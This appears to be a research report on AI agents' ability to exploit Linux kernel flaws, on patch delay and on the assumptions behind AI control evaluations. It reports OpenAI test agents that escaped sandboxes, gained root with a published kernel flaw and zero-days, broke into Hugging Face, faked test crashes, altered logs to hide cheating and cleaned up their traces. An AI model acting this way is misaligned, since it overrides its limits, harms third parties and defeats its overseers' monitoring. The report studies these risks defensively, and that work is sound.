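| Writing an exploit | A patch or an advisory | All of the code |
| Finding a new flaw | The software itself | The flaw and the code |

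The claim that an agent needs "no novel capability" to become root on an unpatched machine covers only running or adapting a published exploit, where somebody else has already found the flaw and shown how to use it. Whether an agent can run the exploit as published or has to adapt it depends on the machine. For example, the first public exploit for Copy Fail worked on hosts without containers, so an agent inside a container would have needed more than the published code.

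No published test seems to measure running or adapting existing exploits separately. Researchers usually want to know what a model can work out for itself, so they withhold published exploits. The evidence for these two abilities is therefore indirect. A model that can write an exploit from a patch can presumably also run one that a person wrote for others to use, but it needs the code, and an agent whose sandbox blocks network connections may be unable to download it.

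### An early result with 15 flaws

In the best-known test, published in 2024 as *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave agents the CVE descriptions of 15 known flaws. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them, or 87%. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and several open models, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one.

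The sample was too small and too unusual to support a general success rate. Even if it had been random, 13 successes in 15 (87%) would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. It wasn't random, because the researchers could include only flaws they managed to reproduce. Most were in web applications and none was in the Linux kernel. A flaw also counted as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked, and the success rate for single attempts was 40%.

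The agent could also search the web, where exploits for many of the flaws were available, so it may have succeeded by any mixture of running existing exploits, adapting them and writing new ones. The study is now mainly of historical interest because all the models in it are long out of date.

### From a kernel patch to a crash

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an AI agent could crash the Linux kernel when given the patch for a known flaw, which is a step toward writing an exploit. Kernel flaws are the kind that matter most for privilege escalation. The study used 100 of them from KernelCTF, a Google program that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits. For each flaw, the agent received the patch, the developer's message explaining it, and a virtual machine running the kernel from just before the fix. It had no internet access and a limit of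 ten hours, and it succeeded if the kernel crashed.

| | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reproduced in one run | 56 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Average time per flaw | 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Average cost per flaw | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Cost per success, including failed attempts | $7.18 | $9.91 |

A second run with the stronger model reproduced 52 flaws, and the two runs together covered 63. If every flaw had been equally hard, two runs with these success rates would have covered about 79. A third run brought the total to 64 and further runs added none, so some flaws were evidently beyond the model however often it tried. Flaws that depend on the precise timing of two operations were especially hard, with a success rate of 29% in the first run, compared with 64% for the others.

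Memorized exploits don't seem to explain the results. The stronger model reproduced 59% of the flaws that developers had patched before its training data ended and 52% of those patched later, a difference that could be due to chance. The success rate fell more, from 56% to 39%, when the researchers removed the developers' messages and left only the changed code.

This suggests that an agent could reproduce some flaws before anyone announces them. But during the three weeks when Copy Fail had a public patch and no CVE number, someone would first have had to recognize the patch as a security fix. Pu and colleagues chose the patch themselves, so their agent did not have to do this.

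The agents reproduced flaws much faster than older software did. SyzDirect, a program that generates test inputs without a language model, reproduced 42 of 100 kernel flaws in its own evaluation, taking an average of 11.7 hours per success. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of the 100 cases. The stronger model reproduced 57 of those 85, averaging 17 minutes per success.

However, a crash shows only that the agent can trigger the flaw. To gain root access, an exploit has to turn the same error into control of the machine. The test kernels also contained a detector that reported memory errors immediately, so some of the successes might have had no visible effect on an ordinary machine.

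People had already exploited all 100 flaws, but most kernel CVEs are never exploited, so the 56% figure can't be applied to kernel CVEs in general. Both models are from 2025, so the figure is also out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

### From a crash to a working exploit

Two similarly named benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, have different standards for success. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers about 1,500 known flaws in open-source programs. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires a working exploit. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Testers can choose which security defenses are active.

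A high score on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that a model could become root. An overall score on ExploitGym is better evidence, but it combines results from three kinds of software. For an agent on an unpatched Linux machine, the relevant result would be the score on kernel tasks with the usual defenses on.

Anthropic's tests on Firefox show that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap can close quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. When Anthropic had the same model try to write exploits for them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced working exploits 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. That figure counts successful attempts, so it may include many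 exploits for the same flaw. A browser engine is a different target from a kernel, but the increase is large enough that older models' failures are weak evidence that a current model can't write an exploit.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Such restrictions help only while publicly available models are weaker. Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict because anyone can download, modify and privately run them.

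In *SoK*, a survey from November, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) assessed how much vulnerability research AI systems could do without human help. By October 2025, before the restricted models of 2026, agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software on their own. Open-weight models reached comparable autonomy within months, but only in finding and confirming flaws.

The survey's scale rates autonomy by how much work remains for a person, and a system reaches a level only if most of its results are correct. A model that finds a few simple flaws by itself can therefore get the same rating as one that finds hundreds of difficult ones. "Confirming" a flaw can mean writing an exploit or proving in some other way that the flaw is real.

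The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests used 70 short security tasks and simulated company networks. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months.

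By the same comparison, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks. Those closed models are newer than the ones in *Patch-to-PoC*, so by the summer of 2026 an open-weight model could probably use a patch to crash an unpatched kernel. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Patch-to-PoC* test with an open-weight model.

Open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. AISI cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

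### Finding new flaws

According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human help. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* announced on November 4, 2026, that a system of AI agents had found 948 local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and written a patch for each. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), the agents used an unreleased cybersecurity model. They identified 2,308 possible flaws, triggered 1,724 of them and wrote working root exploits for 948. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw, including work on candidates that led nowhere.

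The agents turned 55% of the flaws they could trigger into root access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the tests used a standard Linux distribution in virtual machines, with its security protections on. In July, a similar run with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced exploits for 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The newer model produced exploits for almost six times as many flaws, at about 40% of the cost per flaw.

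Ten days after the run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion, partly because of independent work by Linux developers. If these groups don't overlap, about 545 flaws were still private. A fully updated machine with the same distribution would have been vulnerable to most of those. People review each exploit and patch before OpenAI reports it to the kernel's maintainers, and this review takes much longer than 30 hours.

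A test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had more failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in finding new flaws in real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14% to 17% of the challenges at each of the easy, medium and hard levels. GPT-6 Astra's better result on hard than on medium challenges suggests that the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for a model, or that there were few challenges at each level.

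### A simulated company network

Breaking into a network takes more steps than exploiting one flaw. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for the model to find. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

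| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built some of their own tools. Constantin reports that AISI had not seen this before on its test networks.

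The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network, but it might have failed every time on a different one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result can't be assigned to one of the four levels, because an intruder can get through a network with stolen passwords or faulty settings as well as with software flaws. It shows that a model can combine many steps over many hours without help, which is useful for judging whether an agent could make use of root access once it had it.

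### Does patch delay still matter?

Patch delay matters much less against the strongest models, because they can find flaws themselves, and a fully patched machine is not much safer from them than a neglected one. OpenAI's agents found hundreds of ways to become root on a standard system with its protections on, and installing every available update would not have closed those that had no fix. For such models, the earlier exposure estimate is a lower limit because it counts only flaws with public exploits.

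But the different abilities don't cost the same, and they are not available in the same models.

| Ability | Cost in tests | Reliability in tests | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or adapting a published exploit | Not measured | Not measured | Probably most current coding agents |
| Triggering a known kernel flaw from its patch | About $7 per success | 56% in one run | OpenAI models from 2025, probably open-weight models since |
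| Finding a new kernel flaw and writing a root exploit | About $1,280 per flaw | 55% of triggered flaws | An unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol at about $3,090 |

The $7 buys only a crash, while the $1,280 buys a root exploit with a proposed patch. The $1,280 is also an average over a very large run, so someone who spent just that much couldn't expect to find exactly one flaw. Still, a published exploit saves nearly all of this work.

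$1,280 is cheap for a company looking for flaws but a more serious obstacle for a deployed agent, whose user pays for its computing and may notice the bill. OpenAI's agents also worked together in purpose-built test environments, whereas an agent on a developer's laptop has one machine, and a failed attempt could crash it in front of the user. Running a published exploit on a machine that is months behind on patches would use little computing and be harder to notice.

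A company that runs a weaker open-weight model to save money may have an agent that can't find a kernel flaw but can run a program from the internet. Prompt patching protects against that agent, but this protection may not last long. GPT-5.6 Sol could find new kernel flaws by July 2026, and if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of similar ability should appear by about February 2027. The lag may be longer for this skill than for the tasks AISI measured.

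Finding new flaws also adds to the number of known ones. Once the kernel's developers publish fixes for OpenAI's 948 findings, an agent on an unpatched machine can try to work backward from the fixes to the flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000, largely because of AI. For software in general, The Hacker News cites Google figures of 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. A machine two months behind on patches therefore lacks more fixes than it would have a year earlier.

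Attackers do not seem to have become faster yet. Lbath and colleagues examined public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to the first attack, even though disclosures more than doubled in 2026. This counts against predictions that AI would immediately lead to attacks within hours of every fix. But these records mostly cover outside attackers, so they can't show what an agent already on a machine would do.

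Patch delay therefore still affects how many models could gain root on a given machine and how much effort they would need. But patching promptly no longer justifies treating the kernel as a secure barrier against the strongest models.

### What the tests leave out

None of the main tests had people trying to stop the agent. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders and don't penalize agents for setting off alerts, and Thesis9 makes the same point about Zero Energy. On a real network, failed attempts may set off alarms before one succeeds, which could give defenders a chance to stop the agent. But few companies watch their machines as closely as Cloudflare did during Copy Fail, and fewer still watch developers' laptops that closely.

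The tests also provide little evidence about models with their safeguards on. AISI had the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards switched off for Zero Energy, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra should not expect the same results. Safeguards include separate systems that detect and block misuse, as well as training the model to refuse harmful requests. They could also stop a deployed agent that begins writing an exploit in the middle of an ordinary task, but the published tests don't measure how often they would. Open-weight models offer less protection, because whoever runs the model can remove its safeguards.

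For deployed agents, the largest omission in these tests is whether a model would exploit a flaw without being told to. Researchers instructed the model to attack, so a model with a high success rate might never exploit a flaw while fixing a user's code, or might do so whenever a permission blocked it.

*Patch-to-PoC* contains a little evidence on this, and it is mixed. Pu and colleagues found that when they told the agent not to use certain tools or information, it complied and didn't look for a way around the restriction. But in four cases, an agent that was supposed to trigger a flaw faked a crash instead, which the researchers caught and counted as a failure. Faking a test result is much less serious than breaking into a computer, but in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation left their test environment and attacked outside systems.

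## Incidents in which agents used a known flaw

On July 19, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a published Linux kernel flaw to gain root on one of the company's servers. OpenAI had not asked them to attack the server. No other public report seems to describe agents using a known kernel flaw outside their test environment, so this case provides much of the evidence about real behavior.

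### The server at OpenAI

OpenAI linked the activity to runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must produce working exploits. In its technical report on that summer's incidents, OpenAI writes that the agents noticed a recent, public flaw, CVE-2026-53362, in the kernel of the machine they were running on. They retrieved the exploit, adapted it to the machine and gained root access, and from there they could reach connected systems. Other people had found the flaw and written the exploit, so the agents only had to adapt it. No published test seems to measure that ability separately.

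The server hosted JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied software packages to the test environments. The agents broke out of an Artifactory container. They were only supposed to download packages from the service, so they had probably used another weakness to run commands inside the container. An agent that works in its user's account would start with the ability to run commands.

This is the same flaw whose CVSS score of 7.8 and KEV listing came weeks after its CVE record.

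| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Red Hat opens a bulletin on the flaw | −3 |
| July 2 | First fixed package for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | −2 |
| July 4 | CVE record and public exploit code | 0 |
| July 5 at the latest | Fix for Debian 13 | 1 |
| July 19 | Agents use the flaw at OpenAI | 15 |
| July 20 | Amazon's live patch for one kernel version | 16 |
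| August 27 | KEV listing | 54 |
| August 30 | Deadline for US federal agencies | 57 |
| September 7 | Fix for one of the Ubuntu 26.04 kernels | 65 |

OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual requests by Artifactory accounts at 12:03 UTC on July 19, almost four hours before the agents gained root access to the server at 15:59. The alert had no stated connection to the kernel. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, three minutes after agents solved the intended challenge.

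OpenAI is the only source for these details. It let outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days. But METR (2026) focused mostly on July 7 to 13, and the stated scope of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was June 26 to July 13. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so the main facts are probably right. Outsiders have less evidence about why the agents did it.

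### Whether a fix was available

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) warned of a flaw that could let a user inside a container become root on the host. Only version 10 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux had the flaw. Red Hat had released all its fixes by July 14, and its customers could have installed a fix 17 days before the agents used the flaw.

Debian's date is less exact, but Security Arsenal's *Debian DSA-6381-1* (2026), a security company's post dated July 5, refers to Debian's notice as already published. An undated copy of Debian's security tracker lists a fix for Debian 13 but shows Debian 12 as still vulnerable. The faulty code was never in Debian 11's standard kernel or Red Hat's version 9, so some machines on older systems were safer from this flaw than newer ones.

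Amazon released a live patch the day after the agents' attack, but it applies to only one kernel version (AWS, *ALAS2023LIVEPATCH-2026-217*, 2026). Amazon had probably fixed the flaw earlier in its ordinary kernel packages. *CVE-2026-53366* (AWS, 2026) dates the fix for a nearly identical flaw in a neighboring part of the kernel to July 7, and the same packages may well have fixed both.

Ubuntu's fix came much later. OSV's *USN-8727-1* (2026) dates the fix for one Ubuntu 26.04 kernel, a version for computer manufacturers, to September 7. That was 50 days after the agents used the flaw and eight days after the federal deadline. Ubuntu's other kernels probably didn't get the fix much sooner, because only one of the Ubuntu notices that the vulnerability database OpenCVE lists for this flaw has a lower number than this one. The September 7 update also fixed several hundred other CVEs.

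OpenAI has not said which distribution its server ran. If it was Red Hat or Debian 13, OpenAI was about two weeks late in installing the patch. If it was Ubuntu, there may have been no patched package to install.

A workaround existed for unpatched machines, but Red Hat warned that it would break some containers and application sandboxes. A company that relied on such a sandbox to restrict an agent would have had to choose between the sandbox and the workaround.

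### Fifteen days and the usual patch delay

Most companies would probably have been vulnerable on July 19 too. Kotzias and colleagues found that it took an average of 56 days to patch half of the servers with a vulnerable program. In Verizon's data, the median time to patch every affected machine was 43 days after detection. Cloudflare is unusually disciplined and restarts its servers over a four-week cycle. If it had started a cycle with a fixed kernel on July 5, about half of its servers would still have been unpatched on July 19.

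Two of the earlier medians are shorter than 15 days. Qualys found a median of 9 days from detection to closure for KEV flaws, and the organization in *Speedrunning the Maze* took a median of 13.2 days for advisories that required a patch, which covered flaws that regulators wanted fixed urgently. As far as anyone knew in July, CVE-2026-53362 was in neither group. Qualys's survival curve starts at the KEV listing, which was still 39 days away.

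A strict two-week rule might not have prevented the attack either. If the fix reached a Debian 13 server on July 5, its owner could have followed the rule and still waited until July 19, the day of the attack, to install it.

Outside OpenAI, nobody had reason to think the flaw was already in use. On July 23, four days later, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* told administrators that exploit code was public but no attacks had been reported. The announcement underestimated the threat, but its recommendation to patch as soon as possible was good advice.

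### Why the usual warnings missed it

CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog in the same week that OpenAI published its report. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* found no other reports of attacks using it, so the listing seems to rest on OpenAI's disclosure. A laboratory exploit would not normally qualify a flaw for KEV, but these agents started in a test and compromised a real server, which CISA evidently counted as an attack.

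OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, warned its members about the flaw the day after the listing and 57 days after Red Hat's first fix. It took the KEV entry as a sign of "exploitation in the wild", which is the natural reading, although the only publicly known attackers were a company's own AI agents.

EPSS was no help. The public records of the flaw don't include its EPSS estimate for July 19, but an analysis on OpenCVE put the estimate below 1% on August 28, the day after the KEV listing, and SOCRadar gave it as 1% a few days later.

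The forecast may still have been sound. The sensors that supply EPSS with data could not have detected an attack inside OpenAI's research network. A single attack also cannot refute a low probability. If 1,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being attacked within the month, attacks on about ten of them should be expected.

The more serious problem is that EPSS forecasts whether a flaw will be exploited anywhere, not whether an agent will exploit it on a particular machine. An attacker looking for victims across the internet will prefer flaws that work on many machines. An agent already on one machine only needs a flaw that machine has, and it may not matter to the agent whether anyone else uses it. An EPSS score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that the risk from the agent is 1%. That figure could be far too low for a machine with a matching flaw, and too high for a machine whose kernel was never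 affected.

The flaw's other ratings would not have prompted quick action either. OpenCVE's history shows a CVSS score of 7.0 before the later 7.8, so some administrators had a score before mid-August, but it was not high enough to make the flaw stand out. OpenCVE also lists the flaw as not automatable, which leads to later deadlines under the new federal rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

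Perfect patching would not have prevented the better-known incident of that month. Between July 11 and 13, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI says the July 19 activity on its own servers was not part of the break-in and did not contribute to it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents gained | What they used | Could prompt patching have stopped it? |
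|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Administrator access to Artifactory | Zero-day | No |
| July 8–9 | Access to the internet | Zero-day | No |
| July 11–13 | Access to Hugging Face's production systems | Exposed credentials and newly found weaknesses | No |
| July 19 | Root on an OpenAI server | Published kernel flaw | Possibly |
| July 19, separate run | Administrator access to Artifactory and connected systems | Key material left by earlier agents | No |

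The agents first reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory. OpenAI blocked that route and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through another unknown flaw.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Agents used exposed credentials, along with weaknesses they discovered in Hugging Face's systems, to eventually run commands on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the platform. Installing updates does not revoke leaked credentials, so Hugging Face or the affected users would have had to find and cancel them.

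On July 9, two agents separately gained root access in the virtual machine that surrounded their sandbox. OpenAI has not explained how, so they may have exploited a known flaw that had not been patched. Either way, they also needed a zero-day to get past the network controls.

On July 19, agents based on a different internal model gained administrator access without the kernel flaw, using key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage. OpenAI's log also shows agents reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43, more than an hour before the entry for root access through the kernel, so they probably didn't need the kernel flaw to read them. If the server had been up to date, the agents would have lost one route to root but kept the other route to administrator access, and some of the models may have been able to find a new kernel flaw.

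### Would production safeguards have stopped the agents?

The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' agents, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a public version, was also involved, but with reduced safeguards.

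OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It says its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses, and that auto-review, in which a second model reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. It also says that adding the production instructions and software around the model could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure during the test to less than a hundredth of its previous level.

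The filters are the weakest evidence about deployed agents. ExploitGym's tasks call for exploits, so a filter has grounds to flag a run from the start. With an agent asked to repair a program, a filter has no such grounds until the agent departs from that task. A hundredfold reduction in attacks on infrastructure would be more useful evidence, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the starting rate. If an agent had attacked infrastructure in one run out of ten before, it would still do so in one out of a thousand, which is rare for a single user but not for a company that runs thousands of agents a day.

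Auto-review is the most relevant of the three because it examines what an agent is about to do. But OpenAI designed it for actions that require elevated permissions, and a local exploit starts with ordinary permissions. The published results concern the Hugging Face incident and don't show whether auto-review would have caught the kernel attack. The feature also works only for customers who have turned it on.

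On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now says some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The test conditions were unusual in other ways too. OpenAI's models had made many attempts at 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and never solved one. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised in Artifactory. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents.

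An ordinary task can be impossible, for example because a file is missing or a link doesn't open. On May 8, an agent in training could not open the links in a spreadsheet task. It tried and failed to compromise Artifactory to reach the internet. Another agent had to set a particular time stamp on a test website's post, but the site had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, and changed the time.

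Neither agent in the two training cases used a published kernel flaw, and neither was working for a customer. Their tasks had nothing to do with security, but an obstacle in the task was enough to make each agent look for root access. Together with the July 19 incident, these cases weaken the assumption that an agent will look for root access only when someone asks it to break into something.

### Attackers who use agents

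Human attackers have also started to use agents, and seem to rely mostly on familiar methods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on November 24 that such attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

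The Centre's account is the best evidence that patching still helps protect against attackers who use AI. It also suggests that OpenAI's July incidents, which involved many zero-days, are not typical of what companies now face. The attackers in the Centre's account combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, whereas OpenAI's agents included a research model that outsiders could not use.

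But "not novel" covers stolen passwords and careless settings as well as known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks relied on a missing patch, let alone one for a local flaw. The Centre was also describing people who direct agents at a target, so its finding has little bearing on whether a company's own agent would exploit a flaw on the machine where it works.

### One case without a denominator

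In the July 19 case, agents found a matching public flaw, adapted the exploit and used it on a real server two weeks after publication, without instructions to attack that server. This case alone is not enough to estimate how often to expect such incidents. OpenAI would also have to publish how many agents ran on machines with a usable known flaw and did not exploit it.

The estimated rate depends heavily on the total number of agents, which is missing. If one of 100 agents used such a flaw, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. If one of 10,000 did, the upper end would be below 0.1%. These ranges assume that the agents acted independently, but OpenAI's agents shared tools and credentials.

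Published cases are also a skewed sample. They leave out agents that ignore an unpatched flaw, which makes exploitation look more common than it is, but they also leave out agents that become root without setting off an alarm, which has the opposite effect. According to the log, virtual resources that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 on July 19, 26 minutes before OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs. The agents were probably cleaning up after themselves, and on a machine with less monitoring, little evidence might have remained.

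## Assumptions about the host machine in AI control evaluations

A control evaluation tests whether the safety measures around an AI system would hold if the system worked against them. The evaluator assumes that the model is trying to cause a particular harm and measures how often it could do so before being stopped. The safety measures may include a second model that reviews commands, a sandbox that limits what the agent can change, and people who respond to alerts. Most of these depend on a computer. If the agent gains root on that computer, it may be able to disable a measure or alter its records, and the evaluation's result no longer applies.

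Suppose an evaluator finds that a harmful attempt gets past the control measures with probability *p*. Let *h* be the probability that the agent first takes over the host and disables those measures. The attempt then succeeds with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*p*. If *p* is 1% and *h* is 5%, the success rate is about 6%, six times what the evaluator measured. If *h* is 0.1%, the success rate is about 1.1%, so the host makes little difference. Nobody seems to have measured *h* for a real deployment. It must be lower than the chance that the machine has a usable flaw, because the agent also has to exploit the flaw without being stopped.

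The value of *h* also depends on where the safety measures run. A monitor on a separate machine can keep working after the agent becomes root, while one that shares the agent's kernel may not. In its investigation of the July incidents, OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that the graders and monitors ultimately read.

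### A fully patched host

An evaluator can implicitly assume a fully patched host by reporting how well a sandbox performed without describing the kernel underneath. OpenAI's sandbox before July is an example. OpenAI says its controls addressed risks including uncontrolled network traffic, connections to prohibited destinations and too little information about who had made a request. Those controls worked separately from the container but still relied on the kernel to keep the agent inside it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox before agents got around it.

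The patch data contradict the assumption for most organizations. Companies in Verizon's data had patched every affected machine for only 26% of their KEV flaws, and OpenAI's server had a published kernel flaw on July 19.

OpenAI has since found a related problem in its own repairs. In a security sprint, more than 250 people used AI agents to find and fix flaws in over 100 service areas. OpenAI reports that follow-up checks showed a gap between the patches developers had merged into the code and the fixes running on its machines. It doesn't say how large the gap was, and the sprint covered its systems in general, not kernels in particular. But an evaluator who checks only whether a fix has been merged would wrongly count some machines as patched.

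A control evaluation that assumes a fully patched host gives results that are too favorable if the deployed host is missing patches. The error is largest for an agent that can use published exploits but can't find new flaws, because patching removes most of the exploits it could use. The error is smaller for the strongest models, since even a fully patched host would not securely contain them.

### Agents that are poor at finding new flaws

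Developers often describe a model's cyber ability by whether it can find new flaws. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold of its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already reserved the strictest security safeguards for Astra, cyber models and other cyber-related work.

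That is a reasonable way to decide which models could do the most damage. But an agent rated below Critical may still be able to become root on a particular host, because running or adapting a published exploit takes much less ability than finding a flaw.

In the July 19 case, the agents only had to adapt an existing exploit. But OpenAI's models had also been finding zero-days that month, so the case doesn't show that a much weaker model could have adapted the exploit.

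OpenAI has other safeguards besides the threshold. Its August rules require stronger isolation for research in which a computer runs code written by a model, and monitoring of training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that runs a cheap open-weight model on its own servers has neither safeguard unless it sets them up itself. The company might also have chosen the weaker model partly because it seemed safer.

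Here too, the error leads evaluators to underestimate the risk. The error grows as the host falls further behind on patches and shrinks if the agent cannot obtain a published exploit, for example because it has no internet access.

### Test machines and deployed machines

Anyone who applies a test result to a deployed agent assumes that the test machine and the agent's host machine are alike in the ways that matter. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI warns against this assumption, noting that its research settings differ from those in which customers use its models. For instance, models in development may not have finished their safety training.

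The host machines also differ. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages into which OpenAI now divides a model's life. The last column of the table, added here, shows whose patching would matter at each stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards | Whose patches matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI's research servers |
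| Internal use | On employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Employees' computers and internal servers |
| Public release | For people and organizations everywhere | Alignment, filters and later investigation | OpenAI's servers, and customers' machines if the agent runs there |

At the second stage, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Isolation matters less from then on, so an escape test from the research stage is weak evidence about an employee's laptop. At the third stage, OpenAI can't know the patch state of every computer on which a customer starts an agent.

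Formal assessments may not cover every stage either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models and "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is that a model could circumvent oversight. The July incidents took place on internal research machines.

Even the kind of isolation can differ from what an outsider expects. The Stack reported that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on the company's sandboxes on July 1, 2026, and presented micro virtual machines (stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly) as its approach. But OpenAI describes its research sandboxes from that period as containers, at least some of them inside a virtual machine, and it did not require micro virtual machines for them until July 20. Bhardwaj may have been talking about a different system, or one that OpenAI was still introducing.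 Anyone who judged the research sandboxes by his talk would have overestimated the isolation of some of them.

A mismatch between the test machine and the deployment servers can distort a result in either direction. A test machine built from a new image probably has a newer kernel than the servers where the agent will work, which makes deployment look safer than it is. But an evaluator may freeze an old image so that others can repeat the test, and then the test machine may be the more vulnerable one. The difference can be large, since some of the enterprises that Kotzias and colleagues studied patched within days and others took more than a year.

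An agent tested without production safeguards, as in ExploitGym at OpenAI, may go further than a customer's agent would. A test with a new kernel and no safeguards therefore has two opposing errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### How long a result stays valid

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once every 12 months and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. These rules are sensible for a company-wide document, but the publication of a kernel flaw would not trigger either one, even though it can change the safety of a host while the model and its integrations stay the same.

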